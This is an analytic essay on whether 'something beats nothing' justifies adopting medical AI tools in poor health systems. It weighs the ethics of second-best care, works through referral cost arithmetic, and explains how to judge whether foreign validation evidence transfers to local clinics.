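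The defence relies on three principles, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a ministry has $300,000 a year for HIV drugs and 5,000 untreated patients. It can treat all of them with stavudine or 2,000 of them with tenofovir.

Utility means getting the most health from the money. It favours stavudine if each patient gains more than two fifths as much from it as from tenofovir, since 5,000 patients on stavudine would then gain more in total than 2,000 on tenofovir. Equality means narrowing the differences between people's health. Giving tenofovir to 2,000 people would bring them level with patients in rich countries but leave a much wider gap between them and the 3,000 who got nothing. Priority to the worst off also favours stavudine, because people without treatment are the worst off.

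Persad and Emanuel deny that this is an unethical double standard. They agree that it was wrong to withhold HIV drugs from Africans on the mistaken belief that African patients would not take them reliably. They justify different treatment by what else the money could do, since a country where most people already have essential medicines gives up less when it buys the expensive drug.

They also accept that their conclusion depends on the figures. Extending treatment from 90% of patients to all of them may cost so much that the money would be better spent on improving the drug. And they concede that arguments from solidarity, which favour equal care even when it is somewhat less efficient, are appreciably stronger within one country than between countries. A ministry that gives radiologists to the capital and software to the districts is treating its own citizens differently, so the comparison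 between Chicago and Botswana does not settle whether this is permissible.

If the software works, the three principles support it much as they support stavudine. But the utility calculation requires a rough estimate of how much each patient gains, which doctors had for stavudine and the ministry doesn't yet have for the software.

### Objections from global health

Critics at the medical charity Médecins sans Frontières objected that clinicians who knowingly give an inferior drug violate their duty to help patients and avoid harming them. They argued that such rationing might be right in a sudden emergency, but that over many years it leads everybody to treat the shortage as natural. They also pointed out that campaigners had brought down the price of HIV drugs by refusing to accept it.

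Persad and Emanuel's answer on the first point is convincing. Leaving a patient untreated is no kinder than giving a drug with side effects, just as a surgeon doesn't protect patients by refusing to operate for fear of causing pain. On prices, they replied that demanding the best drug for everyone may not make it cheaper. They also called it manipulative to deny people the second-best drug to pressure manufacturers. Some patients might choose to go without as a protest, but others would suffer for a strategy they never agreed to.

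The critics were right that a cheaper standard can last longer than it should. In 1997 the WHO recommended penicillin and chloramphenicol for bacterial meningitis in poorer countries, and the safer ceftriaxone in rich ones. Chloramphenicol can stop the bone marrow from making blood cells. The WHO did not recommend ceftriaxone as the first choice in poorer countries until 2005, after it had become a cheap generic drug. Persad and Emanuel use this example to show that standards can reasonably follow prices. But for those eight years, patients in poorer countries ran a greater risk because the safer drug cost more.

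This dispute about prices looks different for software, because a company can copy a program for almost nothing once it has built it. Much of what a ministry pays is therefore open to negotiation. A ministry that makes a local test a condition of purchase could get the company to pay for the test, whereas requiring a radiologist in every district would not make radiologists cheaper.

*Standards of Care in Global Health* (2017), a commentary on Persad and Emanuel, suggests that their question may matter only in wealthy nations, "where there really is a choice to be made". Aid agencies, drug companies and foundations help to decide which treatments reach poor countries. The point also applies to a district whose software is donated. But a ministry can usually decline the gift or ask for a trial first, and the donor shares the duty to justify the choice.

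Marlink (2017), in *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, agrees that the perfect should not block the good, but adds that "the good may become the enemy of the better". Once a health service has partly dealt with an emergency, people become complacent. After a few years of automatic readings, a finance official may see no reason to pay for radiology training, although radiologists also identify fractures and tumours that tuberculosis software does not detect. A ministry that accepts the software as a stopgap should therefore set a date to review it and keep a budget line for the staff it stands in for.

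### Staff, supplies and the rest of the budget

A more basic objection is that detecting an illness helps only if somebody can treat it. *Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* (McCoy, Bihorac and colleagues, 2025) takes its framework from the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer. Farmer called for the highest standards of care everywhere, a position Persad and Emanuel reject. He held that good care needs staff, "stuff" (medicines and equipment), space, systems and social support. McCoy and colleagues point out that a program could predict sepsis perfectly and still save nobody in a hospital without antibiotics and fluids. More than half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity, and one month's fee for cloud computing could buy essential medicines.

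*Artificial intelligence in prehospital emergency care systems in low- and middle-income countries* gives the example of a tool that advises an ambulance crew to put a breathing tube into a patient's windpipe. The advice may be medically correct but useless if nobody in the crew can insert the tube or the hospital has no intensive care bed.

These points count against the second premise, that the tool does more good than harm. They also change what the ministry should compare the tool with. The software has to do better than the nurses, drugs or bus fares that the same money would buy.

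*Building health systems capable of leveraging AI* lists questions for health services, such as whether they have enough trained staff, essential supplies for all patients, and a financing plan showing which services would lose money. It concludes that only services with lasting strength in all five areas it covers should begin to consider AI. Taken literally, this would rule out most of the world's health systems, and the article finds American health care lacking on some of these points. It also says that no single threshold of readiness fits every place and tool, which is more sensible but hard to reconcile with the stricter rule. X-ray software for a disease whose drugs are in stock, for example, requires much less of a health service than a tool that advises on intensive care.

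Dahir and Muse (2026), in *Foundation first*, apply similar reasoning to Somalia, which has a lively telecoms industry but uneven electricity supplies, poor routine data and weak primary care. Good phone coverage could make a country look more ready for AI than its clinics are.

By contrast, Prince, Ong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* that governments must work towards the highest attainable standard of health by every cost-effective means, which may include AI. They call the choice between basic services and AI a "false dichotomy", since remote diagnosis can provide basic services where hospitals would cost too much. They would accept slightly lower quality if many more people got care that was good enough.

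Prince and colleagues defend wider access to AI only for tools that evidence shows to improve on the status quo, so even their argument requires a comparison with present care. They accept that poor care can be worse than none, because wrong diagnoses lead to wrong treatment. They also consider who is left worse off, since better average results may not be enough if those people are mostly the already disadvantaged. They do not want AI to take priority over food and safe water, and they expect much of their analysis to apply to rich countries.

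### Exploitation, and offers nobody has to accept

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen even when that person agrees and benefits. It was one of the main complaints against the sponsors in the dispute over HIV drug trials. Persad and Emanuel hold that this complaint about research does not apply to ordinary care. Their view is reasonable for a charity clinic that hands out stavudine and gets nothing in return.

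Besides its fee, a company that supplies medical AI may obtain patient data and a record of use that it can show to buyers elsewhere. McCoy and colleagues describe data flowing mostly from poor settings to wealthy institutions, while companies and technical experts keep control of the resulting tools. Health services can then come to depend on software they cannot change. Care and research are also hard to separate here, because a company that uses the district's X-rays to improve its product is learning from the patients much as a researcher would.

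The company can answer that the district is free to refuse. If the software helps patients and the hospital agrees to the terms, the deal cannot be morally worse than no deal, and nobody condemns companies for not offering one. Philosophers call this the nonworseness claim, and it has force. Suppose a deal would be worth 10 to the district and 90 to the company. The division looks unfair, but if a rule against unfair deals prevents the deal, both get nothing and the patients lose the 10.

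But the claim applies only if the deal benefits the district, and nobody knows whether a deal for an untested tool will. It also assumes that everybody affected has agreed, when the people who lose a laboratory appointment because of the software's false alarms did not sign the hospital's contract. Vota notes that almost nobody reads fifty pages of terms on a phone, and that people click accept because the alternative is to go without the service. Such agreement does not show that the terms are fair.

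Refusing bad terms can also lead to better ones. In December 2025, Kenya and the United States signed a five-year, $1.6 billion health agreement that critics said would give the Americans access to Kenya's national health database. A consumer group sued, and Kenya's High Court suspended the data-sharing parts. Vota reports that the two governments then amended the agreement to say that Kenyan law prevails. A single district has far less bargaining power than Kenya, which is one reason for the same article's proposal that twenty countries negotiate jointly with the large computing companies.

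A company that is free not to supply its software may still have duties if it does. A doctor has no duty to volunteer in the district, but one who does must still wash their hands, even though the patients would otherwise have had no doctor. Likewise, a company that could cheaply test its software on 500 local films cannot excuse skipping the test by pointing out that it might have supplied nothing. The nonworseness claim compares the untested software only with no software, and leaves out the option of supplying it after a test.

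### What patients get now

The premise that patients would get nothing without the tool is sometimes true. *Deus Sine Machina* gives the example of cancer screening where there are so few pathologists that tissue results take weeks. If AI could identify a growth as low-risk during the examination, the doctor could remove it and throw it away without sending it to a laboratory. This could make a screening programme possible where none is now. Villages on a trekking route are a similar case, because no X-ray machine had ever reached them.

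More often, patients already get some care. In the district, clinical officers read the films, follow rules such as testing anybody who has coughed for two weeks, and refer the patients who worry them. Some films go to the capital. This care misses many ill people but catches some. In Penda's Nairobi clinics, clinicians working without the assistant made more errors than those using it. Comparing the assistant with no care at all would have credited it with every correct decision, including those the clinicians would have made without it.

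Present care increasingly includes chatbots that no health service has bought. Vota says health workers already paste patients' symptoms into ChatGPT but gives no figures, and good ones are scarce. *ChatGPT in healthcare* reports a survey of 747 health professionals, most of them in Ecuador, in which 32% had used ChatGPT at least once by September 2023, less than a year after its release. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* describes a March 2024 study in Lagos, in which doctors, nurses and community health workers answered patients' questions with the free version of ChatGPT, using their own devices and accounts. Because the researchers had asked them to use it, the study shows how easily staff can use a chatbot but provides little evidence of how many do.

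Rich countries have better data on doctors' use of generative AI. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* reports a January 2025 survey of 1,005 British family doctors. A quarter used such tools in their work, and 27% of those users asked them for possible diagnoses. Most had no encouragement from their employer and 95% had no training, but only 3% said their employer had forbidden it. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* points out that such surveys mostly cover doctors in Western Europe and North America, or people who volunteer online. Use in a rural clinic could be lower because of poor connections, or much higher because there is no senior colleague to ask.

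Patients use chatbots too. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. Depending on the country, 46% to 64% of these were about the user's own health. Another AI model rated the answers for safety. It rated 21% to 26% of the conversations high-risk, and 33% to 48% of those about symptoms or existing conditions. Roughly one in four of the conversations that looked safe were rated unsafe once the model took into account what the user had said earlier, such as mentioning an ulcer or past surgery.

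These figures are rough. The participants were paid online workers, not a representative sample of the four countries, and no clinician rated the answers. High risk also does not mean that anyone was harmed. An earlier study with simulated patients, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite, is more alarming but much smaller. In it, ChatGPT suggested unnecessary or harmful medicines in 23 of 27 consultations, including 16 in which its diagnosis was correct.

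Clinicians' unofficial use of chatbots can strengthen or weaken a ministry's case for a tool. If clinicians already ask a general chatbot about drug doses, a tool built on national guidelines could replace something worse. But if the chatbot already catches some of their errors, an official tool will add less than its developers expect. Care also changes quickly, so a measurement from 2024 may be out of date, and clinicians in a trial's control group may be using chatbots. The cheapest way to find out is to ask staff what they use and promise not to punish anyone for answering.

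### An example with referrals

Suppose 1,000 patients come to the district's clinics and 50 are seriously ill. Under present care, clinicians refer 30 of the 50 to hospital, along with 100 people who are well. With the tool, they refer 40 of the ill and 240 of the well.

To compare the tool with present care, somebody has to decide how bad a needless referral is. It costs the patient a day's wages and the bus fare, and takes up a hospital appointment. If each ill person found counts as 1 and each needless referral as minus 0.1, ten needless referrals cancel out one found case. Present care then scores 30 minus 10, or 20, the tool scores 40 minus 24, or 16, and doing nothing scores 0.

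The tool is therefore better than no care but worse than current care. A company that compared it with no care could truthfully report a large benefit, but the district would be worse off if it bought the tool for that reason.

Whether the tool does better than present care depends on the burden of a needless referral, *c*, measured as a fraction of the benefit of finding one ill person. The tool does better when 40 − 240*c* is greater than 30 − 100*c*, so *c* must be below 1/14, or about 0.07. This is because the tool finds ten more ill people but makes 140 more needless referrals, or fourteen for each extra person found.

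| Cost of a needless referral (found case = 1) | Nothing | Present care | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 25 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 20 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 10 | −8 |

In the last row, using the tool is worse than using nothing. This can happen even where the real alternative is nothing. In the earlier example of screening whole villages for tuberculosis, the software flagged 9 ill people and 198 well ones. If each false alarm cancels out a tenth of the benefit of finding a case, the net benefit is about minus 11 found cases. Screening those villages would be worth doing only if a false alarm cancelled out less than 1/22 of that benefit, which is possible if the follow-up is a quick, cheap test at home and unlikely if it is a day's journey to the hospital.

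Reasonable people will disagree about *c*. For a disease that kills quickly and that the hospital can cure, one found case may well be worth fifty wasted journeys, and the tool would easily come out ahead. The ministry, clinicians and patients who bear the consequences should choose the value of *c* before they see the tool's results.

The hospital's capacity also matters. Present care sends it 130 people per 1,000, and the tool sends 280. If the hospital can see only 130 and takes them in no particular order, it will see about 19 of the 40 ill people the tool found, against all 30 under present care, so fewer ill people would be treated even though the tool found more. Seeing the patients with the highest scores first would help, as would raising the threshold to flag fewer people, but both depend on how well the scores separate ill people from healthy ones among local patients.

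Comparing the tool with other uses of the same money can also change the answer. Suppose the licence fee instead paid for bus fares and a training course, and present care then referred 36 ill people and 110 well ones. When each well person referred subtracts 0.05 from the score, the tool beat the original present care by 28 to 25, but the improved present care would score 30.5.

### When the argument holds

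"Something beats nothing" is a good argument for a tool if all of the following are true. Patients must be getting nothing now, or else the ministry has to compare the tool with what they do get. Evidence from similar patients and clinics must show that the tool helps on balance, with a burden per false alarm that local people accept. The health service must be able to treat the people the tool finds without taking tests or staff from patients who already had them. No other use of the money should do clearly more good. The contract should also let the ministry leave and take its data, because otherwise a stopgap can become permanent.

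A tool that reads films nobody would otherwise read, for a disease with free and effective drugs, could meet these conditions. A chatbot that advises clinical officers who already manage most cases well needs stronger evidence. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports that in one study in Kenyan clinics, 7.8% of encounters included harmful advice, which clinicians followed at least in part 59% of the time. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients, but the clinicians did not reliably catch the errors.

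The argument that something beats nothing supports testing a tool more than it supports skipping the test. If its first premise is true and patients now get no care, clinics that wait for the software during a trial lose no care they already have, so a trial is easier to justify than it is where care is good. The trial should also give a clear answer fairly quickly, because a large improvement over no care is easy to see. The second premise, that the tool helps on balance, is a prediction that the trial would check.

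A trial can be worthwhile even for a ministry that expects the software to help. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 75% chance that the software will score 8 points better than present care per 1,000 patients, and a 25% chance that it will score 8 points worse. Using it everywhere at once gains 4 points on average. If the ministry instead uses it in half the districts for six months, it gains only 2 points on average during that time, because half the patients go without the software. If the trial gives the right answer, the ministry then keeps the software only if it is better than present care, which raises the average gain to 6 points. The ministry makes up the loss within another six months, and from then on gains 2 points more per 1,000 patients than if it had used the software everywhere from the start.

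## Judging whether evidence from elsewhere transfers

In the last example, the 75% chance that the software would help was a guess. A foreign validation study should let a ministry make a better estimate. The study's results depend on its patients, machines and records, so a reviewer has to find out which of these differ in the district and how each difference would affect the results.

Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the data a tool is used on differ from the data its developers built or tested it on. Shift can make a tool worse at ranking ill people above well ones, which lowers its AUC. It can make predicted risks too high or too low, or reduce the positive predictive value until most alarms are false. It can also leave the output accurate but useless to the clinic. A ministry can correct predicted risks and predictive values with arithmetic or a modest number of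 local cases, but a tool that no longer ranks patients properly needs retraining or replacing.

A reviewer can work through a foreign study in five steps:

1. Write down who the tool will be used on, with which machine, for what decision, and what happens to the people it flags.
2. Compare the study with that description, using the table below.
3. Recalculate whatever depends only on how common the disease is.
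4. Ask the company for results in the patients who most resemble the local ones.
5. List what is still unknown, and how bad each unknown would have to be to change the decision.

| What differs | What it mainly damages | What to look for in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and case mix | Ranking, predicted risks | Whom the researchers included and excluded, and what the people without the disease had instead |
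| Disease frequency | Predictive value, predicted risks | The share of tested people who were ill |
| Machines and image quality | Ranking, predicted risks | Makes and models, and how many images the researchers discarded |
| How researchers established the diagnosis | The measured result itself | Whether everybody had the same confirmatory test |
| Language and records | Ranking | Which measurements the tool needs, in what units and language |
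| Available treatments | Usefulness of the advice | What staff, drugs and equipment the advice takes for granted |

The first and fourth steps come from Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They point out that a single figure such as the AUC mixes how well the tool works on patients like those it learned from with how much the new patients differ from them. They therefore divide the outside patients into those who resemble the development data and those who don't, and judge the tool on each group. Poor results in the unfamiliar group mean that the tool needs adapting. A developer who plans to use the tool only at home can disregard those results, but a ministry can't, because those are the patients it treats. Poor results in the familiar group are more worrying, because differences between patients cannot explain them.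 When they tried this on predictions of death after heart-valve treatment in a Dutch registry, some acceptable averages hid serious failures in particular groups.

### Patients and case mix

In the evidence on hospital data, the largest drop in performance comes from a COVID-19 tool that moved from Britain to Vietnam. Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024, *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*) trained models on records from Oxford's hospitals to recognise the infection from routine blood tests and vital signs. They tested the models on 72,223 patients in four British hospital groups, including Oxford, and 3,431 in two Vietnamese hospitals. The AUC was between 0.76 and 0.82 in Britain, but the best model scored 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, hardly better than chance.

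The difference in wealth between the two countries may not fully explain the tool's failure in Vietnam, because the patients also differed in a way that has little to do with wealth. The British patients had come to emergency departments with every kind of complaint. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at infectious-disease hospitals that took the most severe COVID-19 cases, and those without COVID-19 usually had some other infection. As Yang and colleagues say, COVID-19 is harder to tell from bacterial pneumonia than from a broken leg. The tool might also have failed in a British intensive care unit, but the study did not test it in one.

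A reviewer should check what other conditions the people without the disease had in the validation study. Tuberculosis software appears more accurate when the comparison group is healthy job applicants than when it is patients with pneumonia or scars from old tuberculosis, and most of the district's patients will be like the second group.

Retraining on some of the Ho Chi Minh City data raised the AUC to 0.707 there and 0.653 in Hanoi. A model trained on that local data alone reached 0.664 and 0.639. The British data therefore helped, but neither approach matched the AUC achieved in Britain.

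Skin-image tools are the usual example of AI that fails on under-represented patients. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) tested three programs that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant. They used 440 photographs of laboratory-examined lesions from Stanford's clinics. The programs had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.94 in their developers' own tests but 0.53 to 0.65 on the Stanford photographs, and all three did worse on dark skin than on light.

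Skin colour explains only part of this. When Daneshjou and colleagues left out uncommon diseases, the AUCs rose to between 0.62 and 0.71. After that change, one program, whose training images included Asian as well as white patients, did as well on dark skin as on light. The lesions were also harder to classify than usual, because the benign lesions doctors biopsy are mostly ones that look suspicious.

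Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the effect of unfamiliar diseases from the effect of skin tone. They trained a model on skin-cancer images and measured its balanced accuracy, the share it classifies correctly averaged over the categories. It scored 0.62 on familiar kinds of cancer and mole, but 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions it had not been trained on, where guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. With the diseases held roughly constant, the gap between skin tones was 0.14, and the worst results were on the lightest skin. This suggests that a clinic that mostly sees eczema and ringworm should first check whether the model was trained on those diseases.

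The evidence for that order is only moderate. The two figures come from different tasks, with only 55 to 77 test images for each skin-tone group, all from the United States. In *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, Kamulegeya, Bwanika and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial app on a small local sample of 123 photographs that patients had sent to a Kampala telehealth company. The app listed the correct diagnosis among its top five for 21 of them, or 17%, compared with the developer's figure of 69.9%. It did so for none of the 33 fungal infections, the most common group. Leaving those out raises the score only to 21 of 90, or 23%, so that group alone does not explain the failure. Skin colour, photo quality and errors in the reference diagnoses may all have contributed.

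Sometimes a tool still ranks patients tolerably well, but its scores have shifted, so the old threshold no longer works. One of the three programs in the Stanford test had the highest AUC, 0.65, but caught only 4% of the cancers at the threshold derived from its own data. At that kind of threshold, it had caught 68% in its original test. The COVID-19 tool had a milder form of the same problem within Britain. Its developers aimed for 85% sensitivity and got between 69% and 84%, depending on the hospital, although the AUC barely changed.

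### Disease frequency

The same tool can give mostly false alarms where the disease is rare, as the software did in the village screening example. Among 1,000 people of whom 20% are ill, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 180 ill people and 80 well ones, so 69% of those flagged are ill (the positive predictive value). Where 1% are ill, it flags 9 ill people and 99 well ones, and the positive predictive value is 8%.

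A reviewer can calculate the predictive value for any frequency of illness. The reviewer first converts the frequency to odds, the ratio of ill to well people, so 20% becomes 1 to 4 and 1% becomes 1 to 99. The next step is to divide the share of ill people the tool flags by the share of well people it flags, here 90% by 10%, which gives 9. Multiplying the odds by 9 gives the odds that a flagged person is ill, which are 9 to 4 where the frequency is 20% and 9 to 99 where it is 1%. Most validation studies give enough information for this calculation.

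Predicted risks go wrong for the same reason. Suppose the developers worked where 20% of people were ill, and the tool gives a patient a 50% risk. The patient's findings have raised the odds of illness from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold increase. In a village where 1% are ill, the same findings give odds of 4:99, a risk of about 4%. A health worker who reads "50%" on the screen would overestimate the patient's risk more than tenfold.

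A poor tool can look good where the disease is common. In Ho Chi Minh City, the COVID-19 tool flagged 91% of patients with the infection, but also 86% of those without it. About 76% of flagged patients had COVID-19, compared with 75% of all patients. Roughly two thirds of the patients it cleared were infected. In Britain, the same tool was right about more than 94% of the patients it cleared, but in Portsmouth, where 5% of patients were infected, a program that cleared everyone would have been right about 95% of them.

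The calculation holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same regardless of how common the disease is. Often they don't, because places with less disease tend to find it earlier. A person whose disease is found by a village campaign before they feel ill may have a nearly normal X-ray, so a reviewer should treat 8% as an optimistic estimate.

### Machines and image quality

In *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening*, Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues (2024) set out to compare the effects of a new country and a new camera on a classifier that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer. On images from the types of camera used in its training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.88 for separating normal images from the rest, and 0.82 for separating precancer and cancer from the rest. On photographs of 580 women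 in six low- and middle-income countries, all taken with one model of Samsung phone, the AUCs fell to 0.65 and 0.60, and the classifier labelled none of the photographs normal.

Ahmed and colleagues then retrained the classifier with phone photographs from five of the countries and tested it on the sixth, Bolivia. The AUC was 0.70 for normal images and 0.79 for precancer. They conclude that the classifier works well across countries if it has been trained on images from the type of camera in use. That is probably right for precancer, where performance nearly recovered, but it is less convincing for normal images, because 0.70 is much closer to the failed result than to 0.88. The Bolivian sample had only 88 women, 15 of them with precancer or cancer. Country and diagnosis were also linked in the retraining data, since every Brazilian woman had precancer or cancer and no Kenyan woman was normal.

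Adding more phone photographs from all six countries eventually raised both AUCs to about 0.9. A team in Zambia retrained the classifier for the same phone and settled on images from 40 women in each category as enough for reasonable performance (*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy*). A new camera can therefore ruin a tool's performance, but fairly few images can restore it if somebody collects them and the developer is willing to retrain the tool.

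X-ray machines can cause similar trouble. Marey and colleagues describe research showing that a program can infer a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Follow-up work attributed much of the resulting difference in performance to machine settings and technical features of the site rather than to race. A reviewer who sees a tool do badly on X-rays from Africa should therefore check the equipment before attributing the problem to differences in the patients.

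Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, reviewed 78 studies of programs that recognise the standard ultrasound views of a fetus. Only 27 tested the program at a centre that had not supplied training data. Accuracy there fell by a median of 0.064, and the middle half of studies had losses between 0.031 and 0.118. These programs typically score about 0.93, so a loss of 0.064 nearly doubles the errors, from 7 in 100 images to about 13. Recognising which view is on the screen is also easier than finding something wrong with the baby.

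The programs' confidence estimates degraded more than their accuracy. Nineteen of the studies measured the average gap between a program's stated confidence and how often it was right. The median gap was 0.08 on familiar data and 0.17 when the machine, the stage of pregnancy or the image quality changed. Programs in this field tend to be overconfident, so a clinic that accepts results above 95% confidence and sends the rest to a specialist may miss far more errors than it expected. Temperature scaling, a simple correction that adjusts all of a program's confidence figures by a single factor, cut the gap by about half. Setting the factor requires some labelled images, which should come from the place where the program will be used.

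A model sometimes performs about as well in a new setting as it did where it was developed. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* describes a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays to separate normal from abnormal films. It scored 0.668 on a measure that combines sensitivity with predictive value, while an earlier model trained on foreign films had scored 0.653 on Vietnamese ones. The two models may not have been tested on the same films, but the difference, if real, is tiny. The COVID-19 tool also kept its ranking ability across the British hospitals, and Price, a law professor, suggests that photographs of the retina may look much the same in any population. A reviewer needs a specific reason to expect a model to perform worse, and one of the better reasons is that the clinic uses a different kind of machine.

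### How researchers established the diagnosis

Sensitivity figures come from comparing a tool's results with reference diagnoses. If those diagnoses are less accurate in one place than another, the tool's measured performance will differ even when its real performance is the same.

Errors in the key, the diagnoses a study treats as correct, can greatly distort a tool's measured accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have tuberculosis and a perfect tool flags only those 100. The study compares the tool with a clinician's opinion, which misses 20 of the ill people and wrongly labels 45 of the 900 well people as ill. The key then contains 125 "cases", of which the tool flagged 80, so the study reports a sensitivity of 64%. Errors can also make a tool look more accurate than it is if it learned from radiologists' opinions and the key consists of such opinions too.

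The Ugandan study compared the app's answers with the majority view of three general practitioners. Some of the app's apparent mistakes may have been the doctors' mistakes, though the doctors would have had to be wrong very often to explain a gap of 17% against 70%. At the Hanoi hospital, some COVID-19 diagnoses rested on rapid tests or on the wording of the notes. When Yang and colleagues looked only at patients with a confirmed laboratory test, the AUC was 0.492, no better than before, so the less certain diagnoses did not explain the poor result.

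If a company's file mixes patients who had a laboratory result with patients who had only an expert's opinion, a reviewer can easily ask the company to report the two groups separately. The reviewer can also ask whether the researchers tested people whose X-rays looked normal. If only people with suspicious X-rays had a sputum test, the study cannot have counted the cases the X-rays missed.

### Language and records

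Software that reads medical records depends on how staff write them. *Medical AI and Contextual Bias* (Price, 2019) describes a program that searched lung cancer records in Washington state to find patients likely to benefit from a targeted drug. It worked well there but badly in Kentucky, partly because staff in Kentucky worded their records differently, even though both groups wrote in English.

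Numerical records can also cause problems. The Vietnamese records included a haemoglobin level of 11 grams per litre, which hardly anybody could survive. It may have been a typing error, or a normal result of 11 grams per decilitre recorded in the wrong unit. The registry also recorded fewer measurements than the British hospitals. To compare the two countries, Yang and colleagues limited the tool to the measurements both had, which lowered its AUC in Britain from between 0.86 and 0.89 to between 0.76 and 0.82. Missing data would therefore have weakened the tool substantially even if Vietnamese patients were no different from British ones. A reviewer can check for this problem in an afternoon by comparing the tool's list of inputs with what the clinic records on a normal day.

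Language models are often tested on written cases, which conceal this kind of shift. Cases that Kenyan or Rwandan doctors write from local practice are much better evidence than American exam questions, because they can include local diseases, national guidelines and the drugs in stock. But whoever wrote the case has already asked the right questions and recorded the answers clearly. In practice, a clinical officer may type a few abbreviations between patients and leave out the symptom that matters. Comparing models with clinicians on written cases can also be unfair to the clinicians, who cannot examine the patient.

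A model that beats clinicians on such cases can therefore reason well from a good record, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a bad one. The reviewer should ask for results on unedited notes from the clinics in question. Even those results don't establish whether patients benefit, as the trial in Penda's clinics showed.

### Advice that suits a richer hospital

All the problems so far make a tool's output less accurate. Price is more concerned with contextual bias, where output is accurate in the place the tool was trained but wrong for the clinic that receives it. For Price, this can occur even if the original hospital gave superb care and treated everyone fairly. *Contextual bias, the democratization of healthcare, and medical artificial intelligence* uses the term more broadly, for any bias that arises because the training data come from a significantly different setting.

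In the clearest example, a surgeon removing what seems to be an inflamed gallbladder notices signs of cancer partway through the operation. The surgeon can go on and remove the cancer, which may cure the patient, or stop and refer the patient elsewhere. Going on requires special skill and instruments, and a mistake can damage the liver or spread cancer cells through the abdomen. It may well be the best choice in a specialist centre, but stopping is often safer in a small hospital. A program trained on the specialist centre's records would learn that patients do better when the surgeon goes on, which is true there but may not be in a small hospital.

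Price worries more about treatment that is possible but works badly without the right support than about advice that a clinic cannot follow. Staff can see that such advice is impossible and ignore it, but a ward may be able to give strong chemotherapy without having specialist nurses to spot the side effects. Repeated recommendations for scans that a hospital can't do may also lead staff to press for a scanner when the money would do more good elsewhere.

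One reply is that all medicine has this problem, since doctors learn in teaching hospitals and then adapt when they move to a rural post. Price answers that a doctor who knows why a textbook prefers one treatment can tell when the reason doesn't apply, whereas many AI tools give no reasons. People also expect these tools to adapt by learning from use, but that requires good records, which the clinics where the tools are most likely to be wrong are least likely to have.

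In 2019, Price could not yet point to a case where this had happened. The nearest known example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments. IBM promoted it as having learned from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a leading New York cancer centre. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies in which its suggestions matched local doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in Denmark, and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. These figures measure only agreement, so we can't tell from them who was right. Denmark is also a rich country, which suggests that treatment habits can differ a lot between good hospitals. Even without knowing who was right, a ministry can see that a tool doctors would overrule in two thirds of cases will either waste their time or, where nobody senior is present to overrule it, change treatment in ways that no one has tested there.

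Diagnostic tools are less exposed to this problem. As Price notes, whether a patient has bleeding on the brain does not depend on which hospital they are in. Tuberculosis software that only gives a score is therefore safer in this respect than an assistant that proposes treatment. To check an assistant, the reviewer could show 50 sample recommendations to a clinician who works in the district and ask whether the clinic could carry out each one, and whether it would still be the best choice with the staff on duty at night.

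### Whether newer models make this a minor worry

Much of this evidence concerns narrow programs trained on one kind of image. General models now learn from far more varied material, so they might handle unfamiliar cases better, and there is some evidence that they do. Kunwor and colleagues also tested a general vision model with no medical specialisation. It scored 0.31 on the unfamiliar skin diseases, compared with 0.21 for the model trained on cancer images. Two models trained on a broad range of skin conditions scored 0.34 and 0.36, and the better of them reached 0.41 with only ten labelled examples of each category.

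All of the models still performed much worse. The general model fell from 0.47 on cancer images to 0.31, and the two skin models from 0.52 to 0.36 and 0.34. In fetal ultrasound, first training on millions of unlabelled images improved accuracy by a median of 0.031, about half of what programs typically lose at an outside centre.

General medical models also perform unevenly across skin tones. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) compares its own skin model with two earlier general medical models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med. Both older models did worst on the darkest skin, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. The new model's score in its worst skin-tone group was much higher, which suggests that developers can reduce the gap, but this result needs some caution because the comparison comes from the team promoting the new model.

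None of these are the strongest general models of late 2026, which may well rank patients better in unfamiliar places. But some of the other differences between settings would remain. A model with 90% sensitivity and specificity still has a positive predictive value of only 8% where 1% of people are ill, and no model can use a measurement that the clinic never takes.

The case for general models is strongest on available treatments, where Price saw the greatest danger. A clinic can tell a language model in plain words that it has no CT scanner, which drugs are in stock and how common malaria is this month. This was not possible with the programs of 2019. Whoever runs the service has to write these instructions, keep them up to date and check that the model follows them. A reviewer should ask to see the instructions, because a good result from a model with detailed local instructions does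 not transfer to the same model without them.

### What a reviewer can conclude on paper

A foreign study is often enough to reject a tool. If the software needs a blood test that the clinics don't do, or recommends treatment that nobody in the district can give safely, there is no point in testing it further. The same is true if the company's own figures imply more false alarms than the laboratory can handle, since the tool will usually do no better than those figures.

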